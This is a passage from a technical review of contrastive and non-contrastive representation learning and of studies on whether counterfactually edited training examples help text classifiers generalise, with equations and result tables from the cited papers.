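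Robinson and colleagues prove that if this correction were perfect and $\beta$ grew without limit, the best possible encoder would map every member of a class to a single point instead of spreading items uniformly. It would place these points so that each is as far as possible from its nearest neighbour. When all classes are equally common, this is the problem of packing balls on a sphere. Such an encoder would have very clear concept boundaries, but only because the theorem assumes we know which items belong to the same class.

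The method raised accuracy on two standard photograph collections, by 7.3 points on STL10 and 3 points on CIFAR100, over the same training without reweighting. On CIFAR10, the gain was slight and disappeared as the number of negatives grew. The method also needed only 60 passes through STL10 to reach the accuracy that ordinary training reached after 400.

Harder negatives did not always improve accuracy. When Robinson and colleagues used the true labels to choose the positives, which also makes the correction for false negatives accurate, accuracy rose with $\beta$ until it levelled off. Without labels, large values of $\beta$ could lower accuracy. Robinson and colleagues attribute the difference to false negatives that the approximate correction does not remove.

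The results on sentences are weak evidence about language either way. Robinson and colleagues report that reweighting matched or beat the baseline on five of six tasks, but the gains were small. On paraphrase detection, accuracy went from 73.6% to 73.9% or 73.5%, depending on $\beta$. They also switched off the correction for false negatives because it caused numerical problems on text.

### Why a low loss can hide a missing feature

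An encoder with a low contrastive loss can pick out the positive example, but it may do so using only one of several features that would each be enough. Robinson, Sun and colleagues study this problem, known as feature suppression. They say an encoder suppresses a feature if its vectors have the same distribution for every value of the feature, and distinguishes the feature if inputs with different values always get vectors in different regions of the space.

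They first show that the loss itself permits suppression. Suppose pictures vary in several independent features, each spread evenly over a sphere, and an encoder outputs only the colour. Alignment is perfect because two altered copies of a picture keep the same colour, and uniformity is perfect because colours are evenly spread. By Wang and Isola's theorem, this encoder reaches the lowest possible loss even though it discards shape. An encoder that outputs only the shape reaches the same loss. Real features are rarely spread so evenly, but the argument shows that minimising the loss does not, in general, guarantee that an encoder learns all the useful features.

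Robinson, Sun and colleagues then looked for the effect in trained encoders. They used Trifeature, artificial images in which colour, shape and texture each take one of ten values, and a second set in which copies of a handwritten digit lie on top of a photograph. They trained 33 encoders on the first set and 7 on the second under varied training settings, then used linear probes to test which features each encoder represented.

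Encoders with a lower loss were better at identifying colour and worse at identifying shape and texture. On the second set, they were better at identifying the digit and worse at identifying the object in the photograph. Robinson, Sun and colleagues suggest that colour and digits are simpler features and serve as shortcuts. Their result qualifies Wang and Isola's, since a lower loss can help one later task and harm another.

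Making the negatives harder, with a lower temperature or a larger $\beta$, led Trifeature encoders to represent shape and texture better and colour worse. Another proposition explains this result. If the anchor, the positive and all the negatives have the same value for a feature, that feature cannot help to pick out the positive, and every encoder that minimises the loss suppresses it.

For the bank queries, this implies that an encoder trained only against other texts about refunds would gain nothing from representing that a text is about refunds. It could learn to tell requests from complaints but stop distinguishing refunds from identity checks. Easy negatives offer some protection, because an identity question that drifted towards the anchor would become a hard negative and training would push it away again. However, the Trifeature encoders lost information about colour even though their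 negatives came from ordinary batches of images.

The proposed remedy, implicit feature modification, makes the test harder without changing which items are in it. For each anchor it moves the positive's vector slightly away and the negatives' vectors slightly closer, which weakens whatever features the encoder currently relies on. Since the gradients all point along $v$, the best such move has a simple form:

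$$\ell_\varepsilon=-\log\frac{e^{(v\cdot v^+-\varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(v\cdot v^+-\varepsilon)/\tau}+\sum_i e^{(v\cdot v_i^-+\varepsilon)/\tau}}$$

Training then uses the average of $\ell$ and $\ell_\varepsilon$. In the refund example without the false negative, $\varepsilon=0.1$ lowers the positive's similarity to 0.7 and raises the hard negative's to 0.8. The positive's weight drops from 0.73 to 0.27, so the modified loss still has a large gradient where the ordinary loss's gradient has begun to shrink. The hard negative's weight stays 400 times the easy negative's, whereas changing the temperature or $\beta$ would alter that ratio.

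On Trifeature this improved recognition of colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures tested. On ImageNet-100 the gain was modest, from 80.4% to 81.1% at the best setting. Training on the modified loss alone did about as well as ordinary training, so the benefit seems to come from combining the two. All these experiments used images.

The problem also occurs with text, for example in image captions. *Reducing Predictive Feature Suppression in Resource-Constrained Contrastive Image-Caption Retrieval* (Yates, de Rijke and colleagues, 2022) describes a small batch with one picture of a kitten and one of a dog. The encoders can match the pictures to their captions by recording only "kitten" and "dog", even if a later search depends on the rest of the caption. Harder negatives would help, but many pictures in the standard COCO collection look alike, so a search for hard negatives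 also finds pictures that fit the caption.

Yates and colleagues added a small network that has to reconstruct, from the caption's vector, the vector that a general-purpose sentence encoder gives the same caption. The reconstruction will fail if the caption encoder has discarded the details. This addition improved retrieval, but only when training stopped rewarding better reconstruction beyond a set level. They rely on retrieval as their measure, which is only indirect evidence that the encoder suppresses fewer features.

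### How training can do without negatives

Without negatives, InfoNCE only pulls positive pairs together, and an encoder can satisfy it perfectly by mapping every input to the same vector, which is called complete collapse. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, distinguish this from dimensional collapse, in which the vectors differ but vary along only a few directions, such as three in a thousand-dimensional space. Wang and Isola produced complete collapse by weighting alignment much more heavily than uniformity. Their encoders still produced good representations when the ratio of the two weights was below about 4.

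Around 2020 several methods for images showed that something other than negatives could prevent collapse. BYOL, which Grill, Strub and colleagues introduced in *Bootstrap your own latent* (2020), uses two copies of a network. The online network sees one altered version of a picture and has to predict the vector that the target network computes for another version. Only the online network learns from the error. The target's parameters $\xi$ then move slightly towards the online network's parameters $\theta$,

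$$\xi\leftarrow m\,\xi+(1-m)\,\theta$$

with $m$ close to 1, so the target is a slow-moving average of earlier online networks.

BYOL, which trains without negatives, beat the contrastive methods of its day on ImageNet. It also depended less on how the pictures were altered, and Grill and colleagues suspect that this lack of negatives is one of the main reasons. According to the survey *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), BYOL loses much less accuracy than SimCLR, a leading contrastive method, when random cropping is the only alteration. This fits the account of feature suppression, since two crops of a picture have similar colours and a contrastive encoder can use colour to tell the crops from the negatives.

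SimSiam, by Chen and He, drops the slow average. One encoder processes both versions of a picture, a small extra network predicts one vector from the other, and a stop-gradient prevents training from adjusting the target vector. A constant output would minimise the loss in both SimSiam and BYOL, so the loss alone does not prevent collapse. Both methods avoid it because of how training proceeds.

VICReg, by Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, prevents constant outputs through the loss itself. Besides pulling positive pairs together, the loss penalises any entry of the output vectors whose standard deviation across a batch falls below a threshold. An encoder could still satisfy this term by copying one useful number into every entry, so another term penalises correlations between entries.

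The uniformity loss compares random pairs of items, as contrastive training does, but it never contrasts a particular positive with particular negatives. VICReg also drops the random pairs and uses only statistics of the whole batch.

### The successors of 2025 and 2026

Like BYOL, joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, predict one vector from another. Balestriero and LeCun argue that many earlier safeguards against collapse in JEPAs still allow degenerate solutions or need careful tuning. Their LeJEPA replaces these safeguards with one requirement, that the vectors as a whole follow an isotropic Gaussian distribution, a multidimensional bell curve with the same spread in every direction.

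They argue for this shape because nobody knows in advance which tasks the vectors will serve. Suppose an encoder records whether a text is a request along one direction, but with a tenth of the spread it gives to the topic. A linear probe then needs a weight ten times as large to use that information, which the usual penalty on large weights discourages. An encoder that gives all directions the same spread puts no task at this disadvantage.

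A regulariser called SIGReg enforces the shape by projecting the vectors of a batch onto random directions and penalising the difference between the distribution of the resulting values and a bell curve. A LeJEPA image encoder trained without a target network or a stop-gradient reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet-1k, a standard test with a thousand kinds of object.

Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, argue that SIGReg does not achieve an isotropic Gaussian in practice, and that this goal conflicts with alignment. Alignment, they argue, ties a vector's length to its direction, whereas in an isotropic Gaussian the two are independent. Their replacement also spreads vectors out without negatives, but it constrains lengths and directions separately. They report that it matches LeJEPA's accuracy on ImageNet-1k in 4.7 times fewer passes through the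 data.

NOVA applies LeJEPA to images paired with text. In *Non-Contrastive Vision-Language Learning with Predictive Embedding Alignment*, Kuhn, Serra and Buettner (2026) trained image encoders on about 130,000 chest X-rays with the radiologists' written conclusions. Each encoder learned to predict the vector that ClinicalBERT, a language model trained on clinical notes, produces for the conclusion. SIGReg kept the vectors spread out.

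Encoders trained with NOVA were better on average at recognising five conditions in X-rays from three sources than encoders trained contrastively. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, NOVA averaged 76.2 with the smaller image encoder, against 72.4 for contrastive training with the same text model. With the larger image encoder, the scores were 76.3 and 71.1.

The difference may not come from the loss alone, because NOVA trained on eight crops of each X-ray, while the contrastive runs used single views. NOVA also provides little evidence about how to learn text representations without negatives, because ClinicalBERT was pretrained and stayed frozen, apart from a small trainable layer on top, and all the tests classified images.

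### What happens on text

LLM-JEPA, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a language model to treat a description and the corresponding code as two views of the same content and to predict the vector of one from the other (*Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, 2025). It improved on ordinary finetuning for Llama and Gemma models. The benchmarks included the mathematics problems of GSM8K, the database questions of Spider, and NL-RX, on which a model turns descriptions into search patterns.

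LLM-JEPA needs naturally paired data, which most text lacks. According to *Semantic Step Prediction* (2026), a later method, Semantic Tube Prediction, was designed to remove that requirement. In *ER-JEPA*, Pu, Fan and Lian (2026) describe a more direct successor that stores earlier training pairs and retrieves relevant ones for further training. They report better results than LLM-JEPA on the same three benchmarks and on NQ-Open, a test of factual questions. They also observe that close alignment between two views does not guarantee accurate predictions.

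LLM-JEPA adds its prediction of vectors to ordinary next-token training, which has negatives built in, so none of this shows that a language model can do without them. Dinh and Vo (2026) similarly note in *The JEPA Paradox in Language* that nobody has observed LLM-JEPA's added loss term in isolation.

Dinh and Vo give a reason why vector prediction might fail on text even though it works on images. A predictor that minimises squared error learns the average of the vectors that could be correct. The hidden patch of a photograph usually resembles its surroundings, so the possible vectors lie close together and their average is a sensible guess. But a gap in a sentence can have several different answers. In "I requested a refund and ___ received it", both "never" and "finally" fit.

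Suppose "never" and "finally" are equally likely and the encoder represents them as (1, 0) and (0, 1). The best prediction is (0.5, 0.5), which leaves a squared error of 0.5 whichever word is correct. The predictor can't reduce this error, but the encoder can bring it to zero by giving both words the same vector. Minimizing the loss therefore encourages the encoder to merge them, even though they distinguish a complaint from a satisfied customer's comment.

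To test the theory, Dinh and Vo trained a text encoder on 100,000 sentences from C4 by hiding short spans and predicting their vectors. They trained an image encoder in a similar way on 100,000 photographs. The image encoder remained stable, but the text encoder soon stopped gaining information from context. Its vectors then became more and more alike, and it did poorly on later tasks. The same pattern appeared in five runs with different samples of sentences.

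The experiment was small, and Dinh and Vo chose a training schedule that let them observe the collapse as it happened, because other schedules caused it too early to measure. They do not conclude that the approach cannot work for language. Data2vec, a 2022 method that also predicts vectors for hidden parts of its input, achieved competitive results on text, according to *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*. Dinh and Vo argue that SIGReg alone offers no guarantee on text, because it constrains the overall distribution of vectors but not how well the context predicts each one.

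### Preventing collapse and drawing a boundary

SIGReg doesn't depend on which text has which vector, and this matters for concepts as well. Suppose four texts again sit at the points of the compass, with a refund request at north, a request to reverse a purchase at east, the complaint about a missing refund at south and the identity question at west. If the complaint and the purchase reversal swap places, the complaint becomes a neighbour of the refund request and the purchase reversal, which is the true instance of the concept, moves to the opposite side, yet $\mathcal L_{\text{uniform}}$ is still −1.35. A requirement on the whole set of vectors can therefore prevent collapse without affecting which texts end up as neighbours.

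Which inputs a contrastive loss groups together depends on the positive pairs. If two refund requests form a positive pair, alignment pulls them together, and the pressure to spread out discourages the encoder from merging anything else with them. This resembles the size principle, in that both penalize a concept wider than the examples require. But the pressure applies equally to everything unpaired, so it pushes two unpaired refund requests apart as much as a refund request and a complaint.

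By Wang and Isola's theorem, training with a very large number of random negatives pushes representations toward uniformity. Random negatives can still help with a boundary when they happen to include near misses, because the softmax concentrates on the closest negatives. If all 77 labels in BANKING77 were equally common, a batch of 256 queries would contain about three complaints about missing refunds. In a general web collection where one text in a million is such a complaint, only about one in 60 batches would include one, even with 16,384 texts per batch.

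A labelled hard negative identifies a particular neighbour as outside the concept, which neither random negatives nor SIGReg can do. Robinson and colleagues' reweighting cannot fully replace the label, because it finds the neighbours but relies on an assumed average rate at which they are false negatives.

That information could also come from sources other than hard negatives. To test NOVA, which was trained without negatives, Kuhn and colleagues compared each X-ray with two phrases such as "atelectasis" (a partly collapsed lung) and "no atelectasis". The encoder therefore had to distinguish a condition from its absence. The difference between the phrases could have come from ClinicalBERT's earlier training or from the radiologists' conclusions, which can state that a condition is absent. Such a conclusion is a positive example for its own X-ray, but it also gives the encoder information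 about what the X-ray does not show.

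## Do classifiers trained on minimally edited examples generalise better?

Counterfactually augmented data contains examples that have been minimally edited to change their labels. It gives a classifier similar texts with different labels, which a random batch seldom contains. Researchers have disagreed since 2020 about whether this helps on unedited text. Most of them measure robustness by accuracy on new domains, and many also report accuracy on edited test items.

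### Large gains on film reviews

Kaushik and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier on 1,707 film reviews and their revisions. A support vector machine, a simple linear classifier that here used word frequencies, classified 80% of original test reviews correctly when trained on the originals, but only 51% of revised ones, no better than guessing. When trained on the revisions, it classified 91.2% of revised reviews correctly but only 58.3% of originals. The linear models treated "romantic" as a sign of a favourable review and "horror" as a sign of an unfavourable one. Workers had no reason to edit such words, so in the combined data the words appear about equally often with both labels and no longer predict either label.

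BERT, an encoder pretrained on a large amount of general text, did better even when trained only on original reviews, classifying 82.2% of the revised ones correctly. The table compares two BERT classifiers, each trained on 3,400 reviews.

| Test data | Trained on originals only | Trained on half originals, half revisions |
|---|---|---|
| original film reviews | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| revised film reviews | 86.1% | 95.1% |
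| Amazon product reviews | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Twitter posts | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 85.3% | 89.4% |

The gains of about 4 to 5 points in the last three rows matter most because the workers had edited none of that text. The revisions helped in 14 of 15 comparisons across the five classifiers and three new domains.

These comparisons hold the number of reviews equal, but 19,000 labelled originals were available. BERT trained on all of them reached 88.3% accuracy on revised reviews, and adding the 1,707 revisions raised this to 93.9% without changing its accuracy on originals. Kaushik and colleagues report results on new domains only for the smaller training sets, so it is unclear whether adding the revisions to all 19,000 originals would have improved accuracy on new domains.

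They also edited examples from SNLI, a natural language inference dataset whose premises describe everyday scenes. In this task, a classifier decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Workers changed either the premise or the hypothesis to produce each of the two other labels, which turned about 1,700 pairs into 8,300.

BERT trained on these 8,300 pairs correctly classified 64.6% of test pairs with revised premises, against 44.6% for BERT trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. It did worse on ordinary test pairs, scoring 73.5% against 77.8%. On pairs with revised hypotheses its lead was smaller, at 69.6% against 66.1%, and BERT trained on 500,000 ordinary pairs beat both with 74.3%. All of these test pairs came from SNLI or from edits to it, so the results don't show whether training on edited pairs helps with other kinds of text.

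### An equal amount of ordinary data

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) ran the missing test in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They used three datasets to train RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT but pretrained on more text. To reduce the influence of chance, they drew five samples of ordinary pairs and did 20 training runs per round, with randomly chosen settings.

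| Training set | Pairs | Distinct words | Distinct four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary SNLI pairs | 8,300 | 6,200 | 60,200 |
| originals and their edits | 8,300 | 4,800 | 42,500 |
| the same originals alone | 1,700 | 3,500 | 21,500 |

Huang and colleagues tested the models on MNLI, which poses the same task with text from ten varied sources. The models trained on edits had no higher median accuracy than those trained on the same number of ordinary pairs, but they did better than models trained on the 1,700 originals alone. They suggest that this improvement came from more varied wording, since the edits roughly doubled the number of four-word sequences. Ordinary pairs add even more variety, because each one describes something new.

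On most of their diagnostic tests, the edited and ordinary data again gave similar results. The exception was the negation test, which adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis without changing the correct answer. Adding about 6,600 edited pairs to the originals made the classifier less robust to this change. It did worse on the test than classifiers trained on the originals alone, and also worse than those trained on ordinary pairs.

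Huang and colleagues also considered cost. An earlier study by Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal found that edited yes/no questions gave similar or worse results than new questions unless the edits were cheaper to produce. For natural language inference, other work suggested that crowd workers take about as long to write an edit as to write a new example. Huang and colleagues saw no obvious value in paying for edits as training data under existing methods, but still recommended them for testing.

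### Why partial editing can do harm

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offered an explanation for the mixed results. In their example, the premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza, and it entails the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something." Changing "eating" to "drinking" turns the hypothesis into a contradiction. The number of children is the same in both versions, so a classifier can't learn from this pair that the number matters. If most training pairs are like this one, the classifier may fail when the contradiction comes from changing "two" to "three".

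They made this precise with a linear model. Each example has a label $y$ that is 1 or −1 with equal probability, robust features $x_r$ and spurious features $x_s$:

$$x_r\mid y\sim\mathcal N(y\mu_r,\sigma_r^2I)\qquad\quad x_s\mid y\sim\mathcal N(y\mu_s,\sigma_s^2I)$$

Both kinds of feature vary around an average that depends on the label. The relation between $x_r$ and the label also holds in new data, but the relation between $x_s$ and the label may not. Least-squares regression on unlimited training data gives the weights

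$$\hat w=\mathrm{Cov}(x,x)^{-1}\begin{bmatrix}\mu_r\\ \mu_s\end{bmatrix}$$

This classifier uses both kinds of feature because nothing in the training data distinguishes them. The invariant classifier, which ignores the spurious features, has weights $w_{\text{inv}}=[\Sigma_r^{-1}\mu_r,\,0]$, where $\Sigma_r$ is the covariance matrix of the robust features.

An ideal edit shifts the robust features of a positive example by $-2\mu_r$, to where negative examples typically lie, and leaves the spurious features unchanged. For a negative example, the shift is $+2\mu_r$. Every value of $x_s$ then occurs once with each label, so the average of $y\,x_s$ over originals and edits is $\tfrac12\mu_s-\tfrac12\mu_s=0$. The spurious features are also no longer correlated with the robust ones, so regression on the combined data gives exactly $w_{\text{inv}}$. Editors can therefore remove the influence of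 spurious features without knowing what they are, as long as they change all the robust features.

Suppose instead that they change only some of the robust features, $x_{r1}$, and leave the rest, $x_{r2}$, unchanged. Then $x_{r2}$ cancels in the same way, since $\tfrac12\mu_{r2}-\tfrac12\mu_{r2}=0$. The regression gives these features a weight of zero even though they are good evidence for the label.

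Joshi and He's Proposition 1 compares the resulting weights, $\hat w_{\text{inc}}$, with the weights $\hat w$ learned without any edits. It measures how far a classifier's output is from the invariant classifier's:

$$\ell(w)=\mathbb E\big[(w_{\text{inv}}^\top x-w^\top x)^2\big]$$

The average is over test data in which the robust features behave as before and the spurious features are random noise, unrelated to the label. If all variances are 1 and $\|\mu_r\|=\|\mu_s\|=1$, the proposition says that

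$$\ell(\hat w_{\text{inc}})>\ell(\hat w)\quad\text{if}\quad\|\mu_{r1}\|^2<\frac{1+\sqrt{13}}{6}\approx0.767$$

Since $\|\mu_{r1}\|^2$ and $\|\mu_{r2}\|^2$ sum to 1, the left-hand side is the share of the robust signal that the editors change. The proposition thus implies that edits that change 70% of the signal would be worse than no edits.

The threshold of 0.767 appears to come from a slip in the proof, and the stated assumptions give 0.5. Write $a$ for $\|\mu_{r1}\|^2$. The error without edits is 1/6, as Joshi and He find, but their expression for the error with partial edits omits the correlation between the edited and unedited robust features, which exists because both depend on the label. The average of $(\mu_r^\top x_r)(\mu_{r1}^\top x_{r1})$ is $2a$, while the proof uses $a+a^2$. With the correct value, the error is

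$$\ell(\hat w_{\text{inc}})=\frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}$$

which is greater than 1/6 only when $a<0.5$. Edits that cover 60% of the signal would give an error of 0.125 and so would help. The correction leaves the main point standing, because edits that cover less than half of the signal still do more harm than good in this model. The exact threshold also depends on assuming that the spurious features are as informative as the robust ones during training.

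### Training on one kind of edit and testing on another

The robust features of real sentences aren't labelled, so Joshi and He sorted the inference edits by type. Lexical edits replace a few words with others of the same part of speech, insertions only add words, and phrase replacements swap a short phrase. Less common edits change a negation, change a number or quantity, or only delete words. They trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. The table gives average accuracy over five random seeds.

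| Training data | Lexical | Insertion | Phrase | Quantity | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| lexical edits | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

A model trained on insertions got 79.3% of insertions right but only 67.8% of lexical edits, 7 points below the model trained on ordinary pairs. On negation, it scored 14 points below that model. Training on phrase replacements gave more even results, perhaps because this broad category includes many changes that could also count as lexical.

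Some of these differences depended on which examples went into the training set. When Joshi and He repeated the experiment with five different samples, the models trained on lexical edits beat those trained on ordinary pairs on all six types. The harm from insertions was more consistent. In both experiments, models trained on insertions were less accurate than those trained on ordinary pairs on four of the other five types.

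Mixing in more ordinary examples largely removed the harm. When only 10% of the 7,000 training pairs were edits, the model trained with insertions scored 80.4% on lexical edits and the ordinary model scored 79.9%. Results were also more favourable on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, where edits made up 683 of 9,427 training examples. Training on lexical edits improved accuracy on all five types of edit tested, including a rise from 57.1% to 66.8% on insertions. Training on negation edits slightly lowered accuracy on lexical edits and phrase replacements. A classifier seems most likely to neglect unedited features when the edits are all of one narrow kind and make up much of its training data.

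### Variety, quantity and a stronger encoder

If narrow edits are the problem, more varied ones should help. Joshi and He tested this by adding one type of edit at a time while keeping the training set at 1,400 examples. Accuracy on MNLI rose as they added more types, and with all types included, training on the edited data gave higher accuracy than training on the same amount of ordinary data.

This advantage disappeared as the training sets grew. On MNLI, edited pairs helped only below about 2,000 examples, and ordinary pairs did better above that. Joshi and He suggest that each new ordinary pair may show another way for a hypothesis to be true or false, while crowd workers keep making the same kinds of edits. That would account for the result of Huang and colleagues, who used 8,300 examples. On yes/no questions, adding more edited data even lowered performance on a second question set.

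Pretraining may also reduce the value of edits. In a comparison on MNLI, BERT scored 60.2% when trained on edited data and 59.7% when trained on ordinary data, a difference within the variation between runs. RoBERTa scored 70.0% with edited data and 73.8% with ordinary data. An encoder pretrained on more text may already use the relevant features in ordinary examples, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

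Joshi and He also found a likely cause of the failure on negation. Most of the original pairs whose hypothesis contained "no", "not" or "n't" were contradictions, and the edits increased that proportion. This would make a classifier trained on them more likely to treat a negative word as a sign of contradiction. On examples where this shortcut gives the wrong answer, edited data led to lower accuracy than ordinary data in two tests (49.6% against 57.5%, and 55.7% against 63.3%). The edits also strengthened the link between entailment and hypotheses that repeat most of the premise's words.

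### Looser edits

One response was to allow larger edits. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a GPT-2 model trained only on positive or only on negative reviews to write a new sentence with the opposite sentiment. They required it to reuse the main concepts of the original, such as "film" or "source material". In one positive review, the writer had rented a Dreamcast console to play a game and couldn't wait to buy the game for another console. An automatic method that swaps words for their opposites changed "unfortunately" to "fortunately", which left the review positive. In the GPT-2 version, the reviewer couldn't recommend the game.

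Howard and colleagues trained RoBERTa on single sentences from film reviews, with 30 random seeds for each condition. To control for quantity, they made all training sets the same size and put 2,203 counterfactuals in each augmented one. They gave GPT-2 the longest neutral opening of the original sentence to continue. The table shows accuracy on Gardner and colleagues' film-review contrast sets and on three new domains.

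| Source of counterfactuals | Contrast sets | Twitter | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 86.9 | 77.9 | 94.7 | 90.4 |
| automatic removal or replacement of words | 86.7 | 77.0 | 93.2 | 90.0 |
| automatic swaps for opposites | 89.4 | 77.6 | 94.2 | 91.0 |
| looser rewrites by GPT-2 | 90.0 | 78.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 |
| human edits | 92.8 | 80.3 | 94.5 | 91.9 |

The looser rewrites beat both automatic methods on every test in the table, but on new domains they beat training on ordinary data by at most 1.5 points. Human edits gave a larger gain on Twitter and a slight loss on Yelp. With BERT and a smaller training set, Kaushik and colleagues found gains of 3.6 to 5.1 points from human edits on the same three sources. The smaller gains here fit Joshi and He's suggestion that edits matter less when the encoder is stronger and there is more ordinary data.

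A rewrite could also differ too much from the original. When Howard and colleagues let GPT-2 write without having to reuse the original's concepts, the classifier did worse on every test set except ordinary IMDb film reviews. Among several constrained rewrites of each sentence, the ones closer to the original gave better results on contrast sets, Twitter and Amazon. Similarity between positive and negative examples therefore seems to help, even if a minimal difference isn't best.

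Two features of the experiment make it hard to say why the rewrites helped. In a sample of 50 rewrites, only about half had the opposite sentiment, so many were mislabelled. The GPT-2 models had also been trained on a separate set of labelled reviews, and the rewrites may have passed on some information from those reviews, which the classifier trained without counterfactuals didn't receive.

### Edits written by a larger model

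Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *DISCO*, kept the edits local but used GPT-3 to produce far more of them. They split each SNLI premise into phrases, removed one phrase at a time and asked GPT-3 for a replacement that would give the pair a chosen new label. A second model, already trained for inference, then checked the results. If the original premise is $P$, the edited one $P'$, the hypothesis $H$ and the new label $l'$, the check uses the change in that model's probability for the new label:

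$$\Delta_{l'}=p(l'\mid P',H)-p(l'\mid P,H)$$

The filter keeps edits that raise this probability enough. It also removes edits that rely on common negation words or repeat too much of the other sentence, the shortcuts that Joshi and He found in the human edits. When people labelled a sample, 83.1% of the DISCO edits had the intended label, about the same as 82.6% for human edits. The DISCO edits also had much more varied wording.

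Chen and colleagues tested the data by training a larger version of RoBERTa on it. The last three columns show accuracy on the two parts of a difficult subset of MNLI, which come from different sources, and on QNLI, a task adapted from a question-answering dataset.

| Training data | Examples | MNLI, part 1 | MNLI, part 2 | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary SNLI subset | 100,000 | 78.0 | 79.1 | 73.4 |
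| all of ordinary SNLI | 549,367 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 64.5 |
| subset plus human edits | 108,330 | 79.0 | 79.0 | 72.8 |
| subset plus DISCO | 165,418 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 77.7 |
| DISCO alone | 75,000 | 79.2 | 79.5 | 79.1 |

Adding DISCO made the training set about 65% larger than the subset, so comparing those two rows doesn't control for quantity. But the model trained on 75,000 DISCO examples alone also beat the one trained on more than seven times as many ordinary pairs, and quantity can't explain that result. Human edits, of which there were far fewer, added almost nothing on these three tests.

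DISCO's advantage may come from how its examples were chosen and checked rather than from the near misses themselves. Chen and colleagues chose SNLI examples that were ambiguous for a classifier, because earlier work suggested that such examples are especially useful for training. The model that checked the labels was also among the best available for this task, so its judgements could improve the smaller model's training regardless of how closely the edits resembled the originals. WANLI offers a partial comparison, since GPT-3 wrote its examples from scratch and people labelled them. A model trained on WANLI's roughly 103,000 examples scored about 76% on both parts of MNLI, lower than the model trained on DISCO alone, but it scored higher than that model on QNLI, at 81.1%.

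DISCO also improved consistency on edited pairs. On one set of difficult SNLI examples, the share of pairs in which the model got both versions right rose from 51.1% to 60.3% after training with DISCO, and to 54.1% after training with human edits. Every edit in these pairs changes the label, so the test cannot measure whether the model is oversensitive to edits that should leave the label unchanged.

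### Adding a contrastive term

Qiu and colleagues kept the human edits and changed the loss. They argue that cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, itself encourages a model to concentrate on the edited words. Consider a positive example with an edited feature of value 1 and an unedited feature $x_c$, and its counterfactual with values −1 and $x_c$. Let $f(x)$ and $f(c)$ be the probabilities that the classifier gives the positive label for the original and the counterfactual. The gradients of the combined loss for the pair with respect to the two weights are

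$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_r}=-\big[(1-f(x))+f(c)\big]\qquad\quad\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_c}=\big[f(c)-(1-f(x))\big]\,x_c$$

If both weights start at zero, $f(x)$ and $f(c)$ are both 0.5. The two examples then push the edited feature's weight, $w_r$, in the same direction, but their effects on the unedited feature's weight cancel. These effects still cancel as $w_r$ grows, because $f(c)$ remains equal to $1-f(x)$. Training on this pair alone would therefore never give the unedited feature any weight, much as in Joshi and He's linear model.

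Their method, PairCFR, adds a contrastive loss:

$$L=\lambda L_{\text{CL}}+(1-\lambda)L_{\text{CE}}$$

For each text, the positives are the other texts in the batch with the same label, and the negatives are all the texts with a different label, including its own counterfactual. The other negatives usually differ from the original text in much more than the edited words. Separating them from it encourages the encoder to represent the rest of the text as well, which should reduce feature suppression.

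A contrastive loss gives the most weight to the closest negatives, and the counterfactual will often be the closest, so PairCFR needs enough ordinary negatives to balance it. Qiu and colleagues similarly say that small batches emphasise the edited features and large ones may dilute them.

Qiu and colleagues trained four pretrained models on the human edits from Kaushik and colleagues. On both sentiment and inference, PairCFR beat six other methods on three of the four new datasets. One of the six was ordinary cross-entropy training on the same edited data, so PairCFR improved on simply adding edits. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that some improvements were slight, though statistically significant.

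Another of their baselines used no human edits. It used a contrastive loss whose negatives were difficult, differently labelled examples from the ordinary training set. With the pretrained model T5, this did better on sentiment than cross-entropy training on human edits, so existing data can evidently supply useful hard negatives too.

The contrastive loss may contribute much less than the extra data. Yang, Hwang and So (2024), in *Relation-based Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Contrastive Learning for Robustifying Natural Language Inference*, measured their effects separately. They produced new inference pairs by replacing nouns, such as "musician" with "guitarist", and by generating whole sentences. For each original pair, they made one new pair with each of the three labels. The contrastive loss pulled the original towards the new pair with the same label and away from the other two.

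On one part of MNLI, RoBERTa scored 58.5% after training on the original SNLI sample and 69.7% with the new pairs added. Adding the contrastive loss raised this only to 70.5%. BERT's scores for the same three setups were 52.1%, 59.5% and 60.1%. The larger gain, from adding the new pairs, is not clear evidence that near misses help, because the models trained without those pairs had much less data. Yang and colleagues also added new examples that kept the original label, so their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of changing the label.

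### Few tests on current language models

Nearly all of these results come from encoders that are small and old by current standards. Published tests on recent generative models seem scarce. *COFFEQA* (2026), a paper on training smaller models to answer questions, says that using counterfactual data to finetune large language models "has received limited attention".

Two other recent papers on generating counterfactuals in several languages include experiments of this kind. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) trained classifiers with model-written counterfactuals and tested them on counterfactuals written by people. On SIB200, a collection of texts classified by topic, these classifiers were generally more robust than classifiers trained without counterfactuals. Because the test examples were also edited texts, the result doesn't show whether the classifiers generalise better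 to ordinary text from a new domain.

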